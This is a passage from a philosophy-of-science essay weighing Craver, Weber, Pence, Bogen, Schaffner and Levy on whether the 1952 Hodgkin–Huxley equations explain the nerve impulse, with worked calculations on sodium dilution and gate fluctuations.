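A formula relates the period of a pendulum to its length. One can use it to calculate either from the other, but only the length is a cause. Shortening the string makes the pendulum swing faster, but one cannot shorten the string by first changing the period. One can rearrange the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in the same way. Hodgkin and Huxley themselves calculated conductance from current, though nobody thinks that the current causes the conductance.

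Craver concludes that equations need a causal interpretation before they can explain anything, and he denies that the 1952 model came with an adequate one. He suspects that modern readers supply it without noticing, because they know about ion channels and find it hard to imagine not knowing about them.

The point about equations is correct, but it holds for every equation in science, and Craver says he has no objection to explanations in mathematical form. The question is therefore whether Hodgkin and Huxley interpreted their equations causally. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that they did. Scientists seldom state that a formula is causal, because the surrounding text and experiments usually make this clear. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that the entry of sodium "causes the rising phase" and that the loss of potassium "causes the falling phase", and they traced both to increases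 in conductance. The voltage clamp also shows the direction of causation, since the experimenter sets the voltage and the conductances change afterwards.

Later in the 2006 paper Craver comes close to conceding this. He discusses Snell's law, which relates the angle at which light enters a piece of glass to its angle inside the glass. The law passes his test for a causal relation, but like the gas law it does not explain the regularity it describes, and he puts the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in the same class. His objection is now that the equations leave out the causes one level down, not that they leave out causes altogether.

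### 3. A lookup table would have served as well

In a 2000 passage that Craver quotes, the neuroscientist Michael Mauk wrote that there was little to learn from the particular mathematics Hodgkin and Huxley used for the conductances. They wanted only the correct outputs for given inputs, so they could have used lookup tables, which list the values without any formula.

This is plainly right for much of the model. A table of the six rates at each voltage could replace the six fitted functions without changing the predictions beyond rounding. A table could also replace the fourth power of n. In the equations, the potassium conductance at any moment determines n, so the table could list how fast the conductance changes at each combination of voltage and conductance.

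Sodium conductance is harder to forecast, because the voltage and the present conductance are not enough. In the 50-millivolt step of the worked example, the sodium conductance passes one tenth of ḡ_Na twice, rising at about 0.35 milliseconds and falling at about 1.7. The voltage and the conductance are the same at both moments, so a table with only those two headings would give the same forecast for both, and one would be wrong. The table needs a third heading, such as how far inactivation has gone. Both kinds of equation that Hodgkin and Huxley considered for sodium include a third quantity.

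So even a lookup table would have to reflect the fact that at least two separately varying quantities underlie the membrane's sodium conductance. This does not identify the quantities, and Craver could accept it and still hold that m and h are mathematical tools. But it makes Mauk's comparison less damaging than it sounds, because the table could not contain just any list of numbers.

### 4. The gating particles were a how-possibly model

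Craver thinks the gating particles give the right results without explaining how the axon produces them. Similarly, a person can multiply correctly by sliding two sticks marked with logarithmic scales along each other, but most people do not multiply that way, so the sticks do not explain how people multiply. Had Hodgkin and Huxley used one or three variables for sodium instead of two, they might have arrived at a quite different physical picture or at none. Craver calls the particles "fictional constructs" and compares them to an imaginary model of the axon made of Swiss cheese. Such a model might reproduce the impulse perfectly, but no reputable journal would let its author claim to have explained the impulse.

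This is fair to the detailed picture of three particles and one. But Craver overstates the case when he writes that Hodgkin and Huxley insisted they had "no evidence whatsoever" for the mechanism they had in mind. They wrote that the *success of the equations* was no evidence for it. The steepness of the sodium conductance gave them separate grounds for thinking that something with a large charge moves in the membrane, though not for any particular number of particles. In a footnote to the 2006 paper, Craver grants that parts of the equations turned out to correspond to features of ion channels, but he calls this "merely fortuitous". That is hard to accept for the moving charge, which Hodgkin and Huxley had inferred from measurements.

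### 5. The account of conductance change was a gap with a name

An account can seem complete because every step has a name. Craver lists words that often give this impression in neuroscience, such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode" and "process". They are harmless as long as everyone remembers that they are placeholders. When people forget, the words hinder progress by giving an illusion of understanding. In the 1952 model, voltage changes the conductances, and the conductances shape the impulse. But saying that voltage changes the conductances only labels an unknown process, and Craver says that the model leaves the explanation to this process.

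The word "channel" began in the same way. Bertil Hille, one of the physiologists who argued that ions pass through protein pores, recalled that prominent scientists regularly objected to the word at Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973, and asked anyone who used it to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications. In 1969 Kenneth Cole wrote to Hille that he worried Hille was pushing some of his channel arguments "pretty far".

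This is the hardest of the five arguments to answer, since nobody in the dispute thinks that Hodgkin and Huxley knew what changed the conductances. But they acknowledged the gap, writing in 1952 that the details of the mechanism would probably not be settled for some time, so their placeholders were harmless by Craver's own standard. The argument also applies only to what changes the conductances, because the steps from conductance to current and from current to voltage have no such gap.

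### How ion channels came to count as real parts

To say that channels are real and gating particles are not, Craver needs some way of telling the two apart. He admits that there is no clear threshold, but he offers five tests:

- A real part has a stable cluster of properties. Biologists have sequenced the channel proteins, worked out how they fold, and described how they respond to voltage and to various chemicals.
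- Independent methods detect it. Researchers can purify channels from the membrane, record from one at a time, alter them by mutation, X-ray them as crystals and see them with an electron microscope. These methods rest on different assumptions, so they are unlikely to share the same error.
- Researchers can use it to change other things. By acting on sodium channels they can alter the membrane potential, for example, or open potassium channels.
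- It exists under the conditions that matter. For a healthy nerve this rules out a part that appears only in diseased cells or contrived preparations.
- It is relevant to the phenomenon. Inactivating the sodium channels with a drug alters the rising phase of the impulse, and injecting current into the cell changes the conductance of the channels. The membrane round the cell's nucleus is just as real, but it is not part of this mechanism.

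Channels passed these tests gradually. Hille and Clay Armstrong started by assuming that ions pass through water-filled pores, that the pores are proteins, that sodium and potassium have different ones, that gates open and close them, and that blocking drugs physically plug them. At first this was another how-possibly model. Hille and his colleagues proposed several such models and ruled some out by experiment and theory, while other lines of research added evidence about the proteins. According to Craver, each new property that researchers could describe made it harder to dismiss channels as a hypothesis pushed too far.

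Craver also requires an account to cover more than the ordinary impulse. It should imply that the impulse fails in the presence of tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, and that the impulse changes with the width of the fibre or the density of channels. It should also cover side effects. When sodium channels activate, for example, there is a very slight movement of charge across the membrane. This movement apparently plays no role in the cell's electrical activity, but Craver counts it as a test of any proposed mechanism. Two mechanisms could produce identical impulses and still differ in such a side effect, so comparing impulses alone could not distinguish them.

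The tests are also useful for assessing the 1952 model term by term, which Craver does not do. The gating particles fail most of them. Their number depended on the power Hodgkin and Huxley chose for the equations, the only evidence for them came from electrical records, and nobody in 1952 could manipulate one kind of particle without affecting the rest. The sodium and potassium currents do much better. Hodgkin and Huxley could change the sodium current by changing the composition of the sea water, the model's totals for the ions exchanged agreed well with tracer measurements, and Cole and Curtis had measured the total conductance by another method in 1939. Only some of the model's terms therefore count as standing for real things by Craver's own criteria.

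### The strong conclusion and the moderate one

In a section heading of his 2006 paper, Craver states the stronger version of his conclusion, that the equations "do not explain the action potential". He adds in his 2007 book, in a sentence that Levy quotes, that the action potential was merely modelled, not explained, until biologists discovered the molecular mechanisms.

The moderate version comes a few pages after that heading, where Craver grants that Hodgkin and Huxley knew a good deal about how ions and currents behave and calls this background knowledge a partial explanation. He adds that the equations carry "considerable explanatory weight" when supplemented with a diagram of the membrane's circuit and details about how membranes and ion channels work. Craver gave one draft the strong title *Why the Hodgkin and Huxley Model Does Not Explain the Action Potential*, but in it he defends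 the claim that the model "alone" does not explain. Levy finds the tone of these discussions uneven and takes the moderate version to be Craver's considered view. Singam and Saraswat, in *Is the Hodgkin-Huxley Model an Incomplete Explanation of the Action Potential?*, also place him among those who find the explanation incomplete.

The five arguments support the moderate version. The barometer and Balmer's formula leave open whether this particular derivation explains. The pendulum argument concerns uninterpreted equations, which explain nothing. The points about lookup tables, gating particles and filler terms concern n, m and h. Together they show that the model does not explain why the conductances change as they do. The strong version also needs the premise that explaining the action potential requires explaining its conductance changes.

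This premise has some merit. Craver writes that the conductance changes "lie at the heart of the explanation", and they do give the impulse its shape. But it is hard to limit the premise to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Pence points out that "conformational change", biologists' phrase for what sodium channels do, still plays much the role that "inactivation" once did. If one unexplained step is enough to spoil an explanation, then nobody has explained the action potential yet. Craver cannot want this result, because he thinks that a complete description of a mechanism would be too unwieldy to use and that the amount of detail an answer needs depends on the question.

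Craver also argues that knowing mechanisms gives more control, and this argument does not depend on history. He says that models of mechanisms let us answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. He illustrates this with experiments by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to avoid the trap by inserting the stick at the end further from the peanut. They kept doing this even after Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. Povinelli's interpretation was that they had learned which action worked without understanding why.

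The 1952 equations have a similar but much less severe limit. Someone who already knows that tetrodotoxin stops the sodium current can set ḡ_Na to zero, and the model will correctly produce no impulse. But no one could have predicted this effect of tetrodotoxin from the equations. An account of the channel as a pore that a molecule of the right shape can plug at least suggests where to look. This is a real advantage, but one of degree, because the equations can be used to answer many questions about changed voltages and ion concentrations, and the channel account can be used to answer those and more. Craver's closing verdict is also a matter of degree. He calls phenomenal models "at best shallow explanations", which is compatible with their explaining something.

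### How much Hodgkin and Huxley disclaimed

Craver also relies on reading Hodgkin and Huxley as insisting that their model is not an explanation. In 2006 he quotes their warning at length, but his quotation ends just before the sentence in which they claim a sufficient explanation. He then narrows the warning in his commentary, saying that they are alluding to n, m and h, and that the hypothesis they decline to support is the one about particles in the membrane. By the end of the paper he accurately describes them as refusing to accept the model "as an explanation of conductance changes", which is a much narrower refusal than the one he first attributed to them.

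Other evidence that Craver cites also fits the smaller refusal. In his 1992 memoir, Hodgkin said that he and Huxley settled for equations because electrical data would give only very general information about molecular mechanisms. Craver gets better support from Cole, who said that the model summarised thousands of experiments in "one neat tidy little package". That sounds like a description of a data summary, but Cole was giving his opinion of somebody else's model.

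Pence reads the warning as a claim about evidence, namely that the clamp records did not favour first-order equations over higher-order ones. Pence adds that the warning presupposes a causal reading, because nobody gathers evidence for or against a merely phenomenal model. That goes too far, since a phenomenal model can fail to match the phenomenon, and researchers check whether it does. The rest of the reading agrees well with the text. In his Nobel lecture, Huxley called the equations a "first approximation" for the actual mechanism of the permeability changes on the molecular scale. Pence concedes to Craver that this shows Hodgkin and Huxley had wanted a molecular explanation, and that "sketch" is a reasonable word for what they got.

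This narrower disclaimer weakens the dilemma that opens Craver's 2008 paper, because that dilemma assumes that Hodgkin and Huxley denied having explained the action potential. If they disclaimed only the mechanism of permeability change, a supporter of the covering-law theory can accept everything they wrote. They derived the impulse from physical laws and the measured conductance changes, and they called those changes a sufficient explanation. They could not derive the conductance changes themselves from first principles, and they did not claim to explain them. The covering-law theory would lead one to expect both the claim and the disclaimer. The barometer and rooster examples still count against the theory.

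### Bogen's more radical view

Craver cites the philosopher Jim Bogen in support. Both deny that the equations explain, but Bogen gives them a different status. Bogen (2005) complains that philosophers who equate explanation with regularities have overlooked other ways scientists use general laws, and he gives examples from neuroscience. *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model*, his 2008 comment on the dispute, identifies one such use. The equations help physiologists apply results from squid axons to other nerve cells, both in the laboratory dish and in the living animal. Much of their importance comes from this use, which does not depend on their explaining anything.

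Bogen judges the fitted terms more harshly than Craver does. In passages that Pence quotes, Bogen calls n, m and h "uninterpreted weighting constants" and says that equations obtained by curve fitting are "neither true nor false". Craver objects that n, m and h describe the conductance changes without explaining them, but such a description can still be accurate or inaccurate. Bogen seems to deny that it can be either. Singam and Saraswat put both men in the incomplete-explanation camp, but that classification therefore fits Craver better.

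Pence has a good reply to Bogen's claim that the 1952 equations are neither true nor false. In the equations, voltage acts directly on sodium inactivation, through the rates for h. Later experiments indicated that the effect is not direct, and physiologists treated this as a mistake in the model, which it could not have been if the equations were neither true nor false.

### The requirement of 2011

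Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the lesson into a general condition on models. A mathematical model of a neural system explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables plausibly correspond to causal relations among those things. The Hodgkin–Huxley model partly satisfies this condition. The terms for the sodium and potassium currents correspond to real flows of ions, and the dependence of voltage on those currents corresponds to a causal relation, but nobody in 1952 could say what n, m and h corresponded to. Other philosophers dispute the condition itself. *Dynamical Models and Explanation* attributes to Kaplan and Craver the further claim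 that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail, and disputes such strong versions of the mechanist view. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) discusses research in computational neuroscience that is hard to fit to the condition. The 2011 paper also can't serve as extra evidence about the axon because, as Levy notes, it treats the Hodgkin–Huxley model as an established case of a model that predicts without explaining.

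## Why does Weber hold that they explain?

In *Philosophy of Experimental Biology* (2005), Weber first defended the equations by arguing that the account of the nerve impulse is an application of physical chemistry to a certain kind of biological system rather than a self-contained biological theory. He calls this a strongly reductionistic position. By 2008 his main argument was that the equations explain because they contain relations that continue to hold when someone intervenes on the axon. Levy describes the change as a move from a version of the covering-law theory towards a causal view of explanation, though Weber kept his interest in physical laws.

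### The heteronomy thesis

Weber's 2005 position, called the heteronomy thesis, is that explanations in experimental biology get their force from the laws of physics and chemistry. "Heteronomy" means being subject to laws that come from elsewhere. Weber does not extend the thesis to evolutionary theory or population biology.

The thesis reflects a doubt about whether biology has any laws of its own. In 1995 the philosopher John Beatty argued that all distinctly biological generalisations are contingent, because they depend on how evolution happened to go. Squid, for example, might have evolved axons with quite different conductances. If an explanation needs laws, and biological generalisations are not laws, the laws in a biological explanation must come from another science. Weber notes that his own reductionism is closely related to Beatty's claim.

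Weber also considers a standard objection to reductionism, that many different physical arrangements can produce the same higher-level property, so no single physical account captures it. He finds this objection powerful against attempts to reduce Mendelian genetics or Darwinian theory, but suspects those theories are special cases.

The axon suits Weber's thesis well because sodium ions obey the same physics in a squid as in a beaker, and charge builds up on a membrane as it does on any capacitor. On Weber's view, biology describes the system the physical laws apply to, including which ions the membrane lets through and when.

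The thesis has difficulty with the rates for n, m and h. These are general relations between voltage and conductance, rather than laws of physics or isolated facts about one fibre at one moment, and they hold for squid axons because squid evolved that way. Without them, the equations describe a leaky capacitor. So by Beatty's standard, the most distinctive part of the explanation is a contingent biological generalisation. A defender of the thesis can classify these relations as circumstances rather than laws, but then the laws explain less than the thesis suggests.

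Craver answered in 2008 that explanations are descriptions of mechanisms, even where the phenomenon can be derived from laws. In his draft against Weber's book, he also gives the mathematics a different role, calling mathematical generalisations important tools for assessing mechanistic explanations. For example, raising the voltage across one square centimetre of membrane by 100 millivolts takes about a picomole of sodium (a millionth of a millionth of a mole). A physiologist can calculate this from the capacitance and the charge on an ion, and then reject any proposed mechanism that lets in less.

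This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the laws alone explain the impulse. A physicist who knew every law in the model but nothing about squid membranes could not have predicted it. But it does not follow that the missing information must describe channels. It might be the measured dependence of conductance on voltage, which Weber's later position allows.

### Invariance and modularity

Weber took his 2008 criteria from the philosopher James Woodward. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000), a generalisation's ability to explain depends on whether it is invariant, not on whether it is a law. A generalisation is invariant if it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalisation can be invariant even if it has exceptions or a limited range.

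The changes that matter most are interventions, which alter one variable in a way that can affect a second only through the first. The relation between barometer readings and storms fails under intervention, but the relation between voltage and sodium conductance still holds when an amplifier sets the voltage.

The voltage clamp is a convenient illustration of Weber's other criterion, modularity, which requires that someone can override one relation without disrupting the others. In a stretch of fibre that fires all at once, with nothing holding its voltage, the ionic currents determine how the voltage changes:

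C × dV/dt = −(I_K + I_Na + I_L)

The clamp replaces this relation with V = whatever value the experimenter has chosen. If the model is modular, n, m and h should depend on voltage in the same way with the clamp on or off. Hodgkin and Huxley measured those dependencies with the clamp on, then restored the original relation and calculated an impulse. The calculation would probably have failed if the clamp had disturbed the other relations, so the close match with real impulses is some evidence that the model is modular.

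Feedback complicates this. Weber (2014) argues in *On the Incompatibility of Dynamical Biological Mechanisms and Causal Graph Theory* that standard causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, cannot adequately represent a well-known model of the fruit fly's daily clock. Like that model, the Hodgkin–Huxley model consists of coupled differential equations, in which voltage and conductance affect each other. A similar problem may therefore arise for a fibre that is free to fire. The problem is less pressing under the voltage clamp, because the experimenter sets the voltage and conductance cannot change it.

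The new criteria also weaken the case for heteronomy. If an invariant generalisation can explain without being a law, then contingent biological generalisations can explain too, and their explanatory force need not come from physics. Weber seems to have softened his claim. In the abstract of a 2006 version of *Causes without Mechanisms*, he writes that the heteronomy thesis "holds true for this case", but in the abstract of the published article he writes only that "there is a sense in which" it does. The published abstract also omits the earlier conclusion that mechanisms "in the narrow sense" are not necessary for causal explanation.

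### What happens if the sodium is cut to 30 per cent?

An example shows what kind of question an invariant relation answers. Take an axon at 18.5 °C and replace 70 per cent of the sodium in the sea water around it with something that cannot cross the membrane. The sodium equilibrium potential depends on the ratio of the concentrations outside and inside:

E_Na = (RT/F) × ln([Na] outside / [Na] inside)

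R and F are physical constants and T is the absolute temperature. At 18.5 °C, RT/F is 25.1 millivolts. Multiplying the outside concentration by 0.3 therefore changes E_Na by 25.1 × ln 0.3, or about −30 millivolts. The standard value of E_Na in normal sea water is +50 millivolts, so the new value is about +20 millivolts.

The effect on the peak follows from the equation for the total current. At the peak the voltage is for an instant neither rising nor falling, so in a stretch of membrane that fires all at once, the inward and outward ionic currents balance. Leaving out the small leak, this gives

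V_peak = (g_Na × E_Na + g_K × E_K) / (g_Na + g_K)

The peak is an average of the two equilibrium potentials, weighted by the conductances. Suppose the sodium conductance at that moment is ten times the potassium conductance, and E_K is −77 millivolts.

| | Normal sea water | 30 per cent sodium |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium equilibrium potential | +50 mV | +20 mV |
| Driving voltage on sodium at rest (−65 mV) | 115 mV | 85 mV |
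| Peak of the impulse | +38 mV | +11 mV |

The peak falls by 27 millivolts. Solving the equations in full should give a somewhat larger fall, because the impulse rises more slowly with less driving voltage, so inactivation and the potassium conductance have longer to develop.

Hodgkin and Bernard Katz had already done experiments of this kind. In *The Effect of Sodium Ions on the Electrical Activity* (1949), they reported that diluting the sodium outside an axon lowered the peak of the impulse by roughly the amount expected from the change in the equilibrium potential. The impulse also rose more slowly, and the resting voltage hardly changed. Hodgkin already knew these results, so the 1952 model can't be credited with predicting them. But he and Huxley took their conductances from clamped fibres, not from the 1949 impulses, so the fitting did not guarantee that the model would match the earlier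 results.

The calculation assumes that lowering external sodium does not alter how the sodium conductance responds to voltage. The clamp records partly support this, because the early current kept its timing when choline replaced sodium. The corresponding calculation for potassium is less reliable. Doubling external potassium should raise the potassium equilibrium potential by about 17 millivolts at this temperature, but when Hodgkin and Huxley changed external potassium, the reversal potential of the late current shifted less than predicted. Relations within one equation can therefore be invariant to different degrees.

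### A question the equations cannot answer

Suppose a mutation changes one amino acid in the sodium channel protein, and someone wants to know how the impulse will change. Nothing in the 1952 equations represents the protein, so there is no variable to intervene on. A physiologist could clamp an axon that had the altered channels, fit new rates to the records and calculate the new impulse. But the new rates would come from the experiment, not the model. Predicting them would require knowing something about what the amino acid does, such as whether it carries a charge that moves when the voltage changes.

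The mutation also limits Weber's claim that Hodgkin and Huxley's false assumptions about gating did not affect the model's explanatory status. Changing the voltage, the sodium or the width of the fibre does not alter the gating machinery, so any account that gives the same conductances will make the same predictions. But a mutation alters the machinery itself, and someone who relied on a false account of it could easily make a false prediction. Weber's claim is therefore right about the interventions that Hodgkin and Huxley had in mind, but not about every intervention on an axon.

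Pence reports in *Potential Controversies* that Craver also accused Weber of wrongly suggesting that Hodgkin and Huxley knew something about voltage-gated channels. The accusation does not weaken the argument from invariance, because Hodgkin and Huxley could measure how conductance depends on voltage without knowing that channels exist.

### Does it matter that the conductances were fitted?

Weber also holds that fitting part of the model to data did not affect its explanatory status. In a passage that Pence quotes, he grants that the model of the conductances was "purely a result of curve fitting" and that Hodgkin and Huxley later tried to give it a physical rationale. On his account, the explanation must therefore come from the rest of the model.

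That defence leaves too little, since the rest of the model cannot produce an impulse without the changes in conductance. A better defence is that the origin of a relation does not determine whether it is invariant. Suppose someone hangs various weights on a spring, measures how far it stretches and fits a line to the results. Because they chose the weights themselves, they can use the line to work out how far the spring would have stretched with a different weight. Likewise, Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their rates to records in which they had set the voltage themselves. By contrast, a curve fitted to barometer readings and storms would not help anyone prevent a storm, because changing the reading does not change the weather.

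Pence defends the conductance terms in another way, by separating curve fitting from model fitting. In curve fitting, a researcher adjusts a stock function, such as a straight line, to the data without assuming that its parameters stand for anything. In model fitting, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about what affects what and uses the data to find the amounts and rates. Pence counts Hodgkin and Huxley's work as model fitting. They had theoretical reasons for making the conductances depend on voltage and time and not on current, and α and β stood for the rates at which particles switch between letting ions through and keeping them out.

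Pence adds that it would be too demanding to insist that a model also explain why those rates have the values they do. Saying that raising the voltage makes a switch more likely is already a causal claim, even if nobody knows what underlies the probability. Modellers today still do not calculate such rates entirely from molecular structure. As for the powers of n and m, Pence compares a wrong number of particles to a wrong estimate of how fast an object was going when it broke a window, since the object still broke the window despite the error.

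The distinction is useful, but Hodgkin and Huxley's procedure does not fit entirely on either side of it. They chose the fourth power of n, and the pair of variables for sodium, partly for convenience, and these choices concern the model's form as well as its amounts. The number of particles also differs from the speed of a thrown object because it is a count of parts. Pence makes a strong case that voltage causes changes in conductance, but a much weaker one for the particular steps in between.

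### Did Hodgkin and Huxley's model make causal claims?

Pence argues more broadly that the model was causal from the start, including its conductance terms, and that Craver and Bogen misread the 1952 paper when they denied this. Pence cites the paper's causal wording and Huxley's Nobel lecture. In the lecture, Huxley spoke of calculating how "our mathematical representations of the nerve membrane" responded to a stimulus, and he described potassium permeability "creeping up" much as if he were watching an experiment.

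Craver could accept that Hodgkin and Huxley talked like this and still say that they did not know enough to give the terms a causal meaning. Pence replies that it depends on how much one has to know. Molecular detail cannot be the standard, since Craver himself allows causes at any level, even a person's socio-economic status. Pence asks instead whether the dependencies in the equations correspond to possible interventions, and counts only interventions that Hodgkin, Huxley or their near-contemporaries recognised. Several do:

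| Dependency in the equations | Intervention that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Each kind of ion has its own equilibrium potential | Changing the concentration of one ion, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with sodium |
| At a given voltage, the sodium and potassium conductances are independent | Blocking one and leaving the other, as physiologists did later |
| Both conductances depend on the electric field across the membrane | Setting the voltage with the clamp |
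| Sodium has a separate inactivating agent and potassium has none | Removing inactivation while leaving the rest of the sodium conductance |
| Temperature and ion concentrations affect the impulse | Warming the fibre or changing the sea water |

Removing inactivation was only a possibility in 1952. Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas did it in 1973 by putting an enzyme inside the axon. This corresponds to holding h constant in the equations and letting m vary as before. The 1973 results also pointed to the error about inactivation that Pence cites against Bogen. A gap of twenty-one years stretches the term "near-contemporary", but Hodgkin and Huxley had already described inactivation as a distinct process in 1952.

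This shows that the model had causal content. For Pence, whether it explained the action potential depends on what "action potential" means. In a "thin" sense, it is the voltage spike that physiologists had known since the nineteenth century, together with effects such as the overshoot, the refractory period and the impulse that follows a long negative current. In a "thick" sense, it is a complex object made up of molecular processes. Pence concludes that Hodgkin and Huxley explained the thin action potential and only sketched the thick one.

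Craver could deny that these are different things to explain, because the thin spike also has a mechanism, which includes channels whether or not a physiologist is interested in them. The distinction may only separate people who want more detail about the spike from people who are content with less. Still, the distinction fits what Hodgkin and Huxley wrote better than Weber's division does. Pence objects that Weber assigns all of their modest remarks to the conductance terms, whereas Huxley, in his Nobel lecture, called the equations in general a first approximation to the molecular mechanism.

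### Schaffner's prototype

The physical laws that Weber invokes hold for every nerve cell, but also for things that are not nerve cells. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner looks for a narrower kind of generality. In *Theories, Models, and Equations in Biology* (2008), he argues against the idea that biology should seek general theories like those of physics. He thinks of a biological theory as a collection of prototypes, models of particular systems that biologists extend by analogy to other organisms. The prototypes are "interlevel", meaning that one model can refer to things of very different sizes, such as ions, a membrane and a whole cell.

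The squid axon is Schaffner's example of a prototype. A physiologist who studies another nerve keeps the form of the equations, measures new constants and perhaps adds a term for another current. The result resembles the squid model closely in some cases and loosely in others. Schaffner calls the model an "emergent unifier" because it brings many cases together by simplifying them. He thinks its explanations are emergent rather than reductive, which is contrary to Weber's 2005 view.

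Schaffner's account describes physiologists' use of the model better than the heteronomy thesis does. It also gives a reason for leaving out detail, since a model that included everything about the squid's membrane would be harder to apply to a crab or a cat. But a formula can cover many cases without explaining them. In the 1880s Johannes Rydberg generalised Balmer's formula to cover the spectral lines of other elements, and the new formula still did not explain why the elements emit those lines. The Hodgkin–Huxley model has a stronger claim to explain than Rydberg's formula because researchers can use its terms to answer questions about interventions. Schaffner's unification therefore seems to need something like Weber's invariance to count as explanation.

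### Can mechanists accept phenomenological laws?

Woodward and another philosopher, Michael Rescorla, objected that the mechanist view rules out explanations scientists give all the time. If a model must describe a mechanism in order to explain, then nobody can explain a balloon's expansion by citing the gas law and a rise in temperature. Siegel and Craver reply that mechanists do not require every explanatory model to describe a mechanism. On their account, a model explains a phenomenon if it describes either an earlier factor that made a difference to it or a relevant feature of its underlying mechanism. They adopt Woodward's own theory of what counts as making a difference.

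Siegel and Craver do not accept every regularity as an explanation. A child at the beach might learn that high tide follows low tide, but low tide does not cause high tide, and preventing one would not prevent the other. They do accept the gas law as explanatory, as in the case of Anna's balloon, because someone can change one of its variables by changing another. Craver put the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in the same class as the gas law in 2006, so the same concession should apply to them. The equations can explain why a particular axon fired, or why its peak was lower in diluted sea water.

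Rescorla's main example is a family of models in which the visual system combines the light reaching the eye with expectations from past experience. According to the mechanists Siegel and Craver, such a model can explain why John sees a green circle on a given occasion, but not why his visual system regularly follows the rule in the model. Explaining that would take some account of how the parts of the visual system carry out the rule.

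Woodward's example is a type of network that retrieves a whole memory from part of it and leaves out most details of real nerve cells. Siegel and Craver answered in 2024 that if the network represents even just the organisation of the real retrieval mechanism, it does explain how retrieval works, however incompletely. The Hodgkin–Huxley model seems to meet this standard, because it represents separate sodium and potassium currents flowing in parallel through one membrane, and a feedback loop between conductance and voltage. It would then partly explain how an axon produces an impulse, and be merely phenomenal only about how the conductances change. Siegel and Craver do not discuss the axon and have not endorsed this conclusion, but it is hard to see how they could avoid it.

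### What is still in dispute

Both sides can accept that a physiologist can use the equations to work out the effect of less sodium but not the effect of an altered protein. They can still disagree about whether an account of the channels gives a different kind of explanation or only answers more questions of the same kind.

Siegel and Craver think it is a different kind. They argue that Woodward's theory was built for relations between earlier causes and later effects, and needs an addition before it can explain how a part contributes to a whole. Suppose surgeons remove a region of the brain and the patient can no longer complete memories. The intervention changed the patient's memory, but perhaps because neighbouring tissue swelled. True statements about what would happen under various interventions therefore may not settle which parts belong to the mechanism.

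*Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* (2019) is more sceptical. It argues that if the components of a mechanism are the causal steps between its input and its output, as some recent accounts hold, then there is no distinctive kind of explanation that runs between levels. Studying the steps between X and Y is still worthwhile, because it shows under what conditions X will keep causing Y. In the case of the axon, physiologists who understand the channels would know when the measured relation between voltage and conductance will hold and when a mutation or a poison will break it. Woodward made a similar suggestion to Siegel and Craver, who agreed but pointed out that a relation depends on many more conditions than the steps in its mechanism. For instance, an axon has to stay above freezing to conduct impulses, but the temperature of the sea is not one of the axon's parts.

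This disagreement makes little practical difference to work on axons. On any of these views, the equations and a few measurements are enough to predict how fast a fibre of a given width conducts, but they are not enough to design a drug that blocks sodium channels in pain fibres without blocking those in the heart.

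## Did the model omit the ion channels or abstract from them?

Craver treats the missing account of the ion channels as a gap in the model, while Weber thinks the equations explain despite it. Levy (2014) argues that leaving out the channels' structure is part of how the model explains. On this view, the model represents the membrane as a large number of tiny gates and shows how their combined effect, which does not depend on how each gate is built, produces the electrical behaviour of the whole cell.

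### Sketches and abstractions

Levy keeps Craver's notion of a sketch, an incomplete description of a mechanism, but contrasts it with an abstraction. A sketch lacks information that scientists don't have and that would improve their explanation, whereas an abstraction leaves out information they consider irrelevant, which would only make the explanation harder to follow.

For example, a model of how a gene variant spreads through a population counts the animals with and without it and ignores nearly everything else about them. Adding each animal's weight would not explain the spread any better unless weight affected survival or breeding. Levy calls this strategy "aggregative abstraction" and thinks it is common in ecology, epidemiology and population genetics.

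Abstracting from something usually means leaving out details one knows. Nobody in 1952 knew how the channels worked, so Levy extends the term to cover leaving out details that the modeller doesn't know but considers unnecessary. Whether Hodgkin and Huxley abstracted from the channels in this sense depends on the historical question of whether they considered those details unnecessary.

### What opens a gate, and what many gates do together

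The question of how the membrane produces an impulse could be about what happens inside the membrane when a gate opens, or about how thousands of separate openings and closings add up to one smooth impulse. Levy concedes that the model hardly helps explain what opens a gate, and finds it implausible that it was even meant to. He claims that it does explain how the openings and closings add up.

That explanation needs only a few assumptions, which Levy calls the discrete gating picture:

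- A gate is either open or closed.
- An open gate lets one kind of ion through.
- A gate's chance of being open depends on the voltage, but not on what other gates are doing.
- The membrane has many gates working side by side.

In this picture, the fitted terms describe gates. In g_K = ḡ_K × n⁴, the constant ḡ_K is the conductance with every potassium gate open, and n⁴ is the proportion of those gates open at a given moment. Likewise, m³h is the proportion of sodium gates that are open. This interpretation doesn't depend on what a gate is made of or which part of it moves.

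### How random gates make a smooth conductance

A single ion channel opens and closes unpredictably. *Interpretation of single channel records* notes that an individual channel is never "50 percent open". A channel with a 0.5 probability of being open is fully open about half the time and closed the rest.

Suppose there are N identical gates, each open with probability p. Count an open gate as 1 and a closed gate as 0. The average for one gate is then p, and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is p(1 − p). If the gates are independent, their variances add, so the number of open gates has an average of Np and a variance of Np(1 − p). The square root of the variance gives the typical size of a fluctuation. Dividing it by the average gives the fluctuation relative to the total:

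√(Np(1 − p)) / (Np) = √((1 − p)/(Np))

With p = 0.5, this gives:

| Number of gates | Average number open | Typical fluctuation | Relative fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.1% |

With a hundred times as many gates, the total fluctuates a tenth as much relative to its average, but only because the gates open and close independently. If they all opened and closed together, adding more gates would not reduce the relative fluctuation.

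During an impulse p changes as well. Take the earlier example of a 50-millivolt depolarisation, and suppose that a piece of membrane has 10,000 potassium gates:

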